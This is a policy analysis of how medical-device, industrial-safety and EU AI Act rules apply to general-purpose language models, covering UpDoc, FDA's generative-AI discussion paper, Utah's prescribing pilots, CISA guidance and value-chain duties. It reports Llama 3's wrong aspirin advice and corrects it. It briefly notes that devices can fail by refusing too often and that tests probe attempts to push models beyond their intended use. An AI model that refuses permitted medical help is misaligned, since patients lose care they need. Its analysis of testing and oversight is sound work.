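Weissman and colleagues describe all the advice as clinically appropriate, but their own table lists aspirin as Llama 3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat an overdose or a severe allergic reaction, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

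*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* was published in a journal in March 2025. Both models it tested date from May 2024, so its percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Its main result still holds after FDA's 2026 revision, because the exemption still doesn't cover advice for emergencies. But the experiment measured what the models wrote, and whether a product is legally a device depends mainly on what its maker intends, so a chatbot can regularly produce device-like advice without being one.

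That argument is weaker for a chatbot that its provider offers specifically for health questions. Martin and Peile argue that the intended use of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care, and that FDA should therefore treat it as an unregulated device. FDA's guidance partly supports them, because software that gives medical recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. The dispute is about whether ChatGPT Health gives such recommendations or only general information.

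### UpDoc: a language model around a fixed protocol

The UpDoc system helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281). In June 2026, its maker announced it as the first software device with a language model that talks to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

A clinician first sets up a treatment plan, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The plan specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets, the rule for changing the dose, and what to do if the patient's glucose is too low or too high. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, or a glucose meter sends the readings automatically. UpDoc's software then calculates the dose from the clinician's settings. FDA calls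 this dosing logic "deterministic", meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model. The consultancy Innolitics compared the summary with UpDoc's patents and concluded, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, that a language model conducts the conversation and turns the patient's words into structured data, while a conventional algorithm determines the dose. The language model's developer is less clear. In January 2024 UpDoc described a platform built on GPT-4 and several Google models, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, but the cleared version may use a different model.

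The fixed protocol prevents the model from making up a dose, but the model can still cause a wrong one by recording a reading incorrectly. Suppose the clinician's rule is to add two units of insulin when the average of three readings is above 120. A patient reports 118, 114 and 122, which average 118, so the dose should stay the same. If the model records 114 as 140, the average rises to about 127, and the software correctly applies the rule but adds two units that the patient should not get. The clinician's maximum dose limits the size of the error, and a meter that sends its readings directly avoids it.

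FDA cleared UpDoc by comparing it with d-Nav, an earlier insulin system with the same intended use. The company submitted software documentation and tests showing that patients and clinicians could use the product safely, but no clinical study. FDA also approved a list of future changes that the company can make without a new clearance, such as new languages, voice commands and additional insulin products, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic. Replacing a language model is not on the list, so the company would have to assess that change under the ordinary rules for modified devices.

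UpDoc's clearance seems to contradict a spokesperson for the American health department, who told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that was "generative AI-enabled". The most likely explanation is that FDA classified UpDoc by its dosing function, which does not use generative AI, and did not count the conversation around it. The spokesperson's statement would then mean that FDA has not authorised a device in which generative AI makes the medical recommendation, even though UpDoc contains a language model. MedTech Dive's summary, that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way", is too broad if the model collects the readings from which UpDoc calculates a dose.

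### How FDA might assess generative devices

FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) presents ideas for regulating devices that rely more heavily on the model. It is not guidance, and it leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that a formal policy could take months or years. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

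The paper proposes to rate each function on two scales. One measures how far the software goes from giving information, through telling someone what to do, to acting under supervision and finally acting alone. The other measures how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives these examples from the paper:

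| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tells someone what to do | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

FDA would look at the substance of the output, which would make it harder for a company to keep a chatbot in a low-risk category through careful wording. According to Hall Render, an instruction may still count as an instruction even if it adds "talk to your doctor" or leaves out words such as "should". FDA also asks how to rate conversations that begin with general information and gradually turn into advice.

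In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. All else being equal, less human oversight makes harm more likely. But an autonomous system that is almost always right may cause less harm than advice that is often wrong and that doctors rarely check, so the grid cannot replace measured error rates. The grid also does not settle which functions are devices or what evidence each part of it requires, as Covington points out.

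FDA's proposed approach to testing generative devices draws on how doctors qualify. Software is normally tested on a representative sample of inputs, but FDA writes that a generative device may have too many possible inputs for this to be practical (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The device would instead undergo a set of competency tests in the form patients or doctors will use, so testing the foundation model alone would not be enough.

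The paper lists ten competencies the device would need, including recognising emergencies, staying within its intended use when users push beyond it, and deferring to a clinician when uncertain. Other tests cover medical knowledge, dose calculations, and whether answers stay the same when someone rephrases a question. A device can also fail by refusing too often or by sending everyone to hospital. The test for staying within the intended use resembles the experiment by Weissman and colleagues, but would include more determined attempts to mislead the model.

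Good test results would not always be sufficient, so FDA describes five ways to confirm them in more realistic conditions:

- running the device on data from past patients
- running it alongside normal care without showing anyone the results
- having trained actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its output on real cases
- conducting a prospective clinical study

Riskier devices would need stronger evidence. Lenz considers these methods reasonable but notes that the paper does not explain how a maker should first specify what a device with such variable output is supposed to do. Without that specification, it is hard to say what counts as a pass.

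### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The discussion paper also asks whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the competency tests regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. (The paper's proposal for a voluntary master file, in which model providers would give FDA confidential information, is a separate matter.)

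Innolitics, which advises device makers and has lobbied for this trade since 2024, argues that a study before sale examines only one version of the model and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can also detect a change that a model provider makes without notice, which is an advantage for products that use a hosted model.

But monitoring also has limits. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. A study of 1,000 conversations would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. If patients then have 100,000 conversations a month with the device, about ten will include dangerous advice. Clinicians who review a random 1 per cent would find such a case only about once every ten months. The trade therefore makes sense only if monitoring concentrates on risky conversations and tracks what happens to patients.

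FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices, but Lenz writes that it has been reluctant to make them. Hospitals may not fill the gap either. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that sellers should keep their products working well after sale but do not always do so.

FDA already applies the idea on a small scale in its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which lets selected American manufacturers supply devices to patients before FDA has authorised them. The devices must support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision, for conditions such as diabetes, chronic pain or depression, and must not pose a potential for serious risk. FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. The manufacturers collect data on patients' results and are expected to apply for authorisation later.

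One participant in the pilot, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive. A manufacturer can also ask the FDA not to enforce rules on informed consent and ethics board review. Such requests deserve particular caution because patients in the pilot are helping produce the evidence that would normally come first.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

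Utah is testing AI that makes some prescribing decisions itself. The state can suspend its medical practice rules for a company for up to 12 months and extend the suspension twice. Its first such agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. Patients pay $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

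At first, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacist. Later, the AI can send renewals directly, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10 per cent. The original agreement let Doctronic move to this second phase after 250 renewals in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the threshold is now 250 for each group of medicines, and the office must still approve the move. The office has also removed two medicines from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms.

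The new threshold is a clear improvement. The approved lists in Utah's pilots contain up to about 200 medicines, so 250 renewals spread across such a list would average little more than one per medicine. Even 250 renewals in one group are limited evidence, because if physicians found no serious errors among them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of cases.

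In a letter on 20 April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the state's AI office.

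Utah has since gone beyond renewals by allowing Nolla Health's AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe pre-approved topical medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, clinicians in its pilots usually start by reviewing a tool's decisions before they take effect, and monitoring is reduced only after the tool reaches a set rate of agreement with them.

These agreements change only state rules. Utah's AI office says they do not affect the FDA's authority over devices, so the software may still need the FDA's permission. An AI that decides on treatment without a professional's review would not fit the American exemption for decision support. The companies must also either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or self-insure. Every prescription goes out under a physician's licence, though in the later phases that physician may not have seen it.

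## Industrial control and critical infrastructure

Unlike many hospitals, chemical plants and waterworks usually have a separate system that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. The harm a general-purpose model can do at these sites depends largely on which of their systems it can reach.

### The layers of a plant

Engineers call the computers that monitor and control physical equipment operational technology, or OT, to distinguish them from the information technology in offices. A common scheme, the Purdue model, sorts both into levels. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with other American agencies and partners from six other countries, lists typical uses of AI at each level:

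| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplies data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Programmable controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Operator screens and control of one process | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
| 3 | Monitoring and data storage for the whole site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
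| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, sometimes working on data exported from the plant |

A plant might need to keep a tank at a pressure of 6 bar. A sensor measures the pressure, and a programmable controller reads the measurement, runs its program and adjusts a vent valve. It repeats this cycle many times a second. A screen shows the operator the pressure and sounds an alarm at 8 bar. At 10 bar, a separate safety system cuts off the flow into the tank, whatever the controller or the operator is doing. This system needs its own sensor, because if it shared one with the controller and that sensor stuck at 6 bar, neither would detect a rise in pressure.

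If a runaway reaction raises the pressure by half a bar per second, the shutdown comes four seconds after the alarm. A language model that takes four seconds to answer would finish its advice just as the safety system acted.

### Where vendors put general-purpose models

The large makers of control equipment have put general-purpose models mainly in engineering software and in tools for analysing plant data. Siemens developed its Industrial Copilot with Microsoft. An engineer describes a task in ordinary language, and the assistant drafts controller code inside Siemens's programming software. Rockwell Automation added a similar assistant to its FactoryTalk Design Studio, and Schneider Electric announced one for its automation software in 2025. ABB's Genix Copilot answers questions about a plant's equipment and performance.

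All four companies worked with Microsoft, and Siemens, Rockwell and ABB launched their assistants with OpenAI models hosted in Microsoft's cloud. A weakness in one model could therefore affect plants that bought their equipment from competing suppliers.

These assistants run well above the controllers, but the code they write ends up at level 1. An inventory that records only where AI is running would miss this influence. CISA also expects more devices with built-in AI that can help engineer and modify process control, which would leave fewer steps between the model's output and the physical equipment.

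### Experiments with controller code and process control

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) examined how much automatic checks improve controller code written by language models. The language model wrote a program, a compiler checked whether the code was valid, and a formal verification tool compared it with stated requirements. Formal verification covers every state that a mathematical model of the program can reach, whereas an ordinary test covers only some situations. When a check failed, the language model received the error and tried again. This raised the share of successful programs from 47 to 72 per cent, and experts' ratings of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10.

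The models in that experiment included GPT-4 and versions of Code Llama, so current ones would probably do much better. But the tool would still need the right requirements. For the machine with a blade under a hinged cover, an engineer could have the tool prove that the motor never runs while the cover is open. Unless the engineer also specified a time limit for stopping the blade, the proof would still succeed if the brake took three seconds instead of one. If the same model writes both the code and the requirements, it may omit the limit from both.

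Other researchers have let a model run a process directly. In *Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control* (2023), Song, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 control heating and cooling in simulated buildings. At each step, the model received a description of the task, some examples and the current readings, and replied with the next setting. GPT-4 did about as well as controllers that had learned the task by trial and error. However, buildings change temperature slowly, and a wrong setting usually only wastes energy or makes people uncomfortable, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would control a reactor.

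Results from real equipment are less encouraging. Models reached roughly 95 per cent accuracy in the OPC UA experiment. At that rate, an operator who gave 40 commands in a shift would get about two wrong actions, which no plant would accept from a conventional controller.

### What CISA and its partners advise

CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT) environments. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information that operators then act on.

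The agencies use "safety" to mean functional safety, so their guidance clearly means that a language model should not decide whether the tank's shutdown system cuts off the flow. It is less clear whether the guidance also covers a model that tells the operator to keep the process running after an alarm. The operator formally makes that decision, but a false statement from the model may determine it. CISA lists unsafe operating conditions among the possible results of false information, so the cautious reading is that models should not advise on safety decisions either.

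For other uses, the guidance is more permissive and accepts AI that recommends actions to operators. But it advises plants to limit active AI control without a human involved, since problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Plants should also be able to switch back to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly.

CISA also prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and gives it no permanent connection back in. In the tank example, a model that only receives data could misjudge the pressure but could not open the valve. This protects the plant better than telling the model not to touch the valve, although an operator could still follow the model's bad advice.

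Frequent false alarms can make human oversight less reliable, and CISA advises operators to compare the false alarm rate with how often real faults occur. Suppose a system checks for a gas leak 10,000 times and there is one real leak. If it detects 99 per cent of leaks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other checks, it will produce about 100 false alarms for the one real leak. Staff who have learned to dismiss the alarm may dismiss the real one too. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a different sensor or their own senses.

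The guidance also tells operators to ask suppliers which AI their products contain and where the models are hosted. It says suppliers should disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice, and operators should control whether AI features are on. These requests are sensible, but a small water utility may not have the bargaining power to insist on them.

### NIST's profile and the binding American rules

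CISA's guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, is developing another voluntary document, a version of its AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan in April. This version is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and then state their requirements in a form developers and suppliers can act on.

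The note says that critical infrastructure needs deterministic behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation, and that AI systems should lose performance gradually when conditions get worse. General-purpose models are poorly suited to the need for deterministic behaviour. CISA points out that developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same input can produce different answers. An integrator can often reduce this randomness, but that does not make the model safer if it then gives the same wrong answer every time.

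One of NIST's examples, autonomous robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers, is more promising for such models because only the protective part has to be fully predictable. The concept note does not mention language models by name, so it is unclear whether the profile will adopt CISA's position on safety decisions. The note also gives no publication date for the profile.

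The binding American rules for plants mostly concern the industrial process, whatever technology controls it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management standard requires employers with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to analyse the hazards and to review changes to technology, equipment and procedures before making them. A plant covered by the standard would therefore have to review the change before connecting a language model to its controls. The standard does not specify how to test the model, but the voluntary guidance could help with that.

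### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). It requires third-party conformity assessment for six categories of product, listed in a European Parliament summary. Four are conventional, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

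Because machinery is now in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that correspond to the AI Act's by 2 August 2028. It will do so through delegated acts, which are detailed legislation that the European Parliament and the Council can block. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

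The new requirements will cover only AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The Act puts a machine's safety component in that class only if product law requires an outside assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" can therefore determine both whether an independent body examines the system and whether the new AI requirements apply to it.

A second list in the Machinery Regulation creates a partial exception. It covers products that manufacturers may assess themselves only if they follow harmonised standards, including logic units that perform safety functions and devices that detect people. On the Commission's reading of the AI Act, these products still count as requiring outside assessment. A camera system that stops a robot when someone approaches could therefore be high-risk even if its model is not self-evolving.

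### Whether a model with frozen weights is self-evolving

Most products use a model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same after the product goes on sale. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers disagree about whether the term covers these models.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training and the model can respond to situations that nobody programmed. Intertek explicitly includes systems that adapt foundation models to a new task. The company sells AI assurance and would benefit from a broad reading, but the regulation's preamble gives that reading some support. According to the text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), lawmakers singled out these systems for their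 "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen language model has at least the first two of these traits.

The regulation's wording suggests the opposite. The preamble excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that engineers have programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen model fits the first half of this description but not clearly the second, since no engineer wrote out its behaviour. The rules on risk assessment are stronger evidence. A passage quoted by IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, requires manufacturers to consider hazards they can foresee at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. This suggests that self-evolving systems change during the machine's life.

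On balance, a frozen model with no memory is probably not self-evolving. The answer can change with the design around the model:

| Design | What can change after sale | Self-evolving? |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps training on data from the plant | Its weights | Yes |
| Frozen weights, but the system stores past events and uses them in later decisions | Its behaviour, through its own records | Probably |
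| Frozen weights and no memory | Nothing in the model | Disputed, probably not |
| A hosted model that the provider replaces | The whole model, by the provider's choice | Probably not |
| A fixed program that a model wrote | Nothing | No |

Replacing a hosted model can also mean that a machine needs a new assessment under the Machinery Regulation. The regulation requires one after a substantial change. A digital change is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes significant new protective measures necessary. A manufacturer may have trouble applying this rule if the model provider changes the model without telling the manufacturer.

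The Commission's guide to the regulation may provide an official answer, though it will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission published four approved chapters in November 2026. The draft on AI safety functions was not among them because the editorial group had not fully agreed on it. Manufacturers may therefore have to choose an interpretation before the regulation applies in January.

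Under the narrow reading, a small model that keeps adjusting one threshold would need an outside assessment, while a large frozen language model with the same safety function might not, even though its behaviour would be much harder to predict. A rule based on whether anyone can specify and verify a model's behaviour would match the risk better than one based on when the model learned it.

### Critical infrastructure under Annex III

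Annex III of the AI Act provides a separate route to the high-risk class for AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Unlike the route through product law, it does not depend on a third-party assessment, so a water utility's AI system can be high-risk even if no product law covers it. ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology, gives traffic management as another example.

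The list of sectors leaves out chemical plants, oil refineries and wastewater treatment. If the tank from the earlier example belonged to a chemical company, an AI system that advised operators on its pressure would not be high-risk under this entry, but the same system at a drinking-water plant might be.

It is also uncertain which systems in the listed sectors are safety components. The Act's preamble describes them as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A model that balances supply and demand on a power grid would not fit this description, because the grid needs it to function. However, under Article 6(1b), any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component. An article carries more weight than a preamble, so a grid controller whose failure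 could cut power to hospitals should count.

Companies normally check their own compliance under the critical infrastructure entry in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The Digital Omnibus lists the AI systems that notified bodies may assess, and the only Annex III systems on the list are biometric. As a result, no independent body checks that infrastructure systems meet the Act's technical requirements before they are used, although authorities can investigate later.

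When a machine is part of the infrastructure, such as a pump in a waterworks, its AI safety component may be high-risk under both machinery law and Annex III. A supplier could argue that the exemption for Section B products prevails. The July amendments specify which assessment procedure to follow when Annex III overlaps with Section A, but do not resolve the overlap with Section B. Accepting the supplier's argument would give the public less protection merely because the safety component is in a pump, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of Annex III.

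### A translation tool in an emergency call centre

Some safety-critical services are not clearly covered by any of the entries. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes an American emergency call centre that receives text messages in 55 languages through an AI translation tool. Two of the researchers visited the centre, which serves a city of 900,000 people, in September 2025. The software company that supplies the tool advertises that it uses Microsoft Azure for the translation. Staff said that Microsoft gives no access to the underlying model or its training data, and their own supplier had given them no evaluation results. The researchers could not establish exactly what kind of model the tool used.

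Simple tests revealed serious limits. The tool was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters. Callers did not learn that a machine was translating their messages, and the dispatcher usually could not read the original, so neither was likely to notice if "he has stopped breathing" was translated as something less urgent.

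In the EU, Annex III lists AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, or helps set priorities for dispatching help, in a separate entry from infrastructure. The supplier could argue that its tool only translates and leaves the classification to the dispatcher. That argument would be weak on safety grounds, because the dispatcher can classify a call only from its translation, but the wording of the entry partly supports it.

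### The case for sectoral rules and the gap they leave

The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to Section B to avoid overlapping rules and simplify the law for manufacturers. A machine builder already has to analyse what happens when a control system fails, so it makes sense to examine the AI as part of that work. The Commission is also more tightly bound than it is for other Section B products, because it has a deadline and must ensure protection consistent with the AI Act. Until there are machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on the Act's own standards.

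The move itself did not delay protection either, since the AI requirements for other regulated products also start in August 2028. But if the Commission misses the deadline, nothing in the law makes the Act's requirements apply directly instead.

A more lasting gap concerns the model provider. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the integrator needs. The delegated acts do not have to reflect this article, so a machine builder could face requirements equivalent to the Act's without the same right to help from the company that trained the model. The provider must still give basic documentation to companies that build on its model, but this is not specific to a press or a robot arm. The Commission could try to close the gap in the delegated acts, but its mandate is to add health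 and safety requirements for AI systems in machinery, and that may not extend to duties for model providers.

Sectoral rules can also treat AI systems in the same plant differently. Pressure equipment is still in Section A, while machinery is in Section B. If one AI system prevents a vessel from bursting and another stops the mixer beside it, the AI Act may apply directly to the first but only through machinery law to the second, even if both use the same model.

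Probably neither section covers an office assistant that a plant engineer asks about valve settings, and at a chemical company the infrastructure entry does not cover it either. The EU's Seveso rules on major accidents still require operators of plants with large amounts of dangerous substances to identify hazards and prevent accidents, including those an AI assistant could cause. That leaves the duty with the operator, which usually knows less about the model than anyone else in the supply chain.

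## What contracts and documents pass between provider, integrator and operator

An operator can allow for a model's weaknesses only if somebody tells it about them. This information has to reach the operator through licences, contracts, technical documents and instructions, and each company writes its part with its own risks in mind. In the hospital example, a medical-device company rents access to a model, builds a treatment tool and sells it to the hospital. The device company accepts the model provider's terms long before it has a product that a regulator could examine.

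### Usage policies and who would notice a breach

The usage policy in those terms sets out what customers may use the model for. It can ban a field such as medical advice outright, or allow it only if a qualified person reviews the output. The treatment tool could meet that condition, because a doctor can read a recommendation before acting on it. But nobody can review a braking command that takes effect within a fraction of a second, so the same condition can rule out direct control of a vehicle or machine even if the policy doesn't mention either.

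The European Commission, in its answers to common questions about the rules for general-purpose models, includes acceptable use policies in the documentation that model providers must give to companies building on their models. A ban in such a policy clearly lets the provider cut off a customer that breaks it. The ban does not by itself keep a product out of the high-risk class, and how much weight a court would give it is uncertain.

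The provider would often have trouble noticing a breach of its policy. A request to summarise a patient's record looks much the same whether it comes from a certified device or a medical student. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers it difficult or even impossible for a provider with many customers to monitor every use, and says that even a provider with few customers may see little of what those customers build. If the integrator runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the provider sees none of its use. The hospital has probably never read the policy, and an authority that inspects the tool enforces the law, not the provider's policy, so many breaches would be discovered only after an accident or a complaint.

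Providers can also cause harm when they enforce their terms by cutting off access. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form. A treatment tool that stopped working in the middle of a ward round could hurt someone. A medical integrator therefore needs a notice period in its contract and a product that fails safely when the model is unavailable.

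### When an integrator takes over as provider

The AI Act adds legal duties to these private terms. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, any company in the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
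- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

A manufacturer of lifts, toys or other products covered by Section A of the Act's Annex I also counts as the provider of an AI safety component that it sells under its own name.

The third case can also apply to operators. If a hospital sets up a general office assistant to recommend treatments, it may become the provider and have to meet the same requirements as a device maker. The hospital's position is less clear if it only offers the assistant to its staff and doctors gradually start using it to compare treatments. Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise and compare job applications, and finds it unclear whether the employer has changed the purpose. A low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many ordinary users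 into providers, but a high one would let a hospital depend on an unassessed tool as long as nobody formally decided to.

Once another company has taken over as provider, the first provider is no longer responsible for that particular system under the Act, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Since the July 2026 amendment, Article 25(2) has specified that this includes, where relevant, giving the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation.

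None of this applies if the first provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The exception protects a company that sells a writing assistant from having to support a medical device that another company builds on it. It also gives almost every provider of a general system a reason to add such a restriction to its terms. An integrator that ignores the restriction still takes on all the duties of a provider but loses its right to help, so the patient gets a product whose maker knows less about the underlying system. Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't settle what form the restriction must take, or whether the provider has to back it up with technical safeguards.

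### The written agreement about the model

Article 25(2) covers only AI systems, such as a finished chat assistant. The medical-device company in the example rents only a model, so the relevant paragraph is Article 25(4), on the written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers.

The original text listed systems, tools, services, components and processes. Most readers took "components" to include models, and the July amendment names AI models expressly. The change followed pressure from the European Parliament. In March, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable.

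Unlike Article 25(2), this paragraph has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses, so it is unclear whether a model provider whose terms prohibit medical use must still sign an agreement with the maker of a medical device. Schnurr's companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes that a clear exclusion should normally free the supplier from this requirement, unless it has a contract concerning the high-risk system and has either marketed its model for such uses or knowingly accepted them.

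The same paper proposes that only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should have duties under Article 25(4). Information would then pass from each company to the next. A medical-device company that rents the model through a cloud company would ask the cloud company for information, and the cloud company would ask the model provider. This is more practical than separate agreements with every supplier, because the integrator cannot identify some of them. But Article 25(4) says very little about contracts further up the chain, a serious weakness that Schnurr acknowledges. The model provider might owe the cloud company only what their contract requires, and the cloud company cannot pass on failure modes it has not been told about. The views are Schnurr's own, but Microsoft, which hosts other companies' models, is one of the corporate members that supported or gave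 input to the paper's series.

On Schnurr's reading, an integrator may request only what it needs to meet a specific duty under the Act, and may ask more about components that have more influence on the system's risks. By that measure, the maker of the treatment tool could ask a great deal about the model but rather little about the software that displays its answers.

The European Commission planned to develop practical guidance on some of these questions during 2026, according to an official announcement in January, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026). The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists responsibilities along the value chain and substantial modification among the topics. Neither set of guidelines appears to have come out yet. Schnurr still called them forthcoming in June, and Uuk's newsletter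 of 24 November reports a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights but nothing on the value chain.

The AI Office may also publish template contract terms that companies could choose to use. The sentence that allows this refers to suppliers of "tools, services, components or processes" and was not updated to mention AI models. The omission probably doesn't matter, since a model can count as a component.

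### What every model provider must document

Article 53 of the Act applies to general-purpose models whatever the final product is, so unlike Article 25(4), it also helps makers of Section B products such as cars and machines. The provider must keep one set of documents for the authorities and another for the companies that build on the model. According to the European Commission, the second set covers the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the inputs and outputs it can handle, instructions for integrating it, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. The provider must supply this second set without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

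These documents are general, though, so they might explain how to send the model an image but not how often it misreads a blurred road sign. An integrator that needs an answer about its own product still has to negotiate to get one.

The AI Office has so far enforced the rules mostly through technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough, according to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE.

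### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

A specialist firm may have fine-tuned the model before the integrator receives it. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act does not say who is responsible for a modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes a model provider if its modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, it only has to document its changes and the new training data.

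A firm that doesn't know how much computation the original took can use fixed values, which another law firm explains in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. They are one-third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for the most capable models and one-third of 10²³ for others. To see how high even the lower value is, engineers can use a common rule of thumb for the computation C that training requires:

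C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A firm that fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of medical text uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 7,000 times as many.

Very few fine-tuners will therefore count as model providers, as the Commission intended, because it wanted to spare companies that build on existing models. But the amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to its effect on safety. A short training run can change how a model answers questions about doses more than a long run on general text would. The integrator still has some protection if the product is high-risk, because the fine-tuner supplies an AI model and so falls under Article 25(4). If the product is a car or a machine, the fine-tuner may have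 no duty under the Act to document what it did.

### What an integrator needs and may not get

Schnurr goes through the requirements for high-risk systems and lists what suppliers might have to share for each. Several items on the list are hard to obtain for a general-purpose model:

| What the integrator needs | Why it needs this | Why it may not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | To build checks around them | The model provider may never have tested the model in this field |
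| Detailed test results | To find weak spots and trace the causes of errors | The provider may consider them commercially sensitive |
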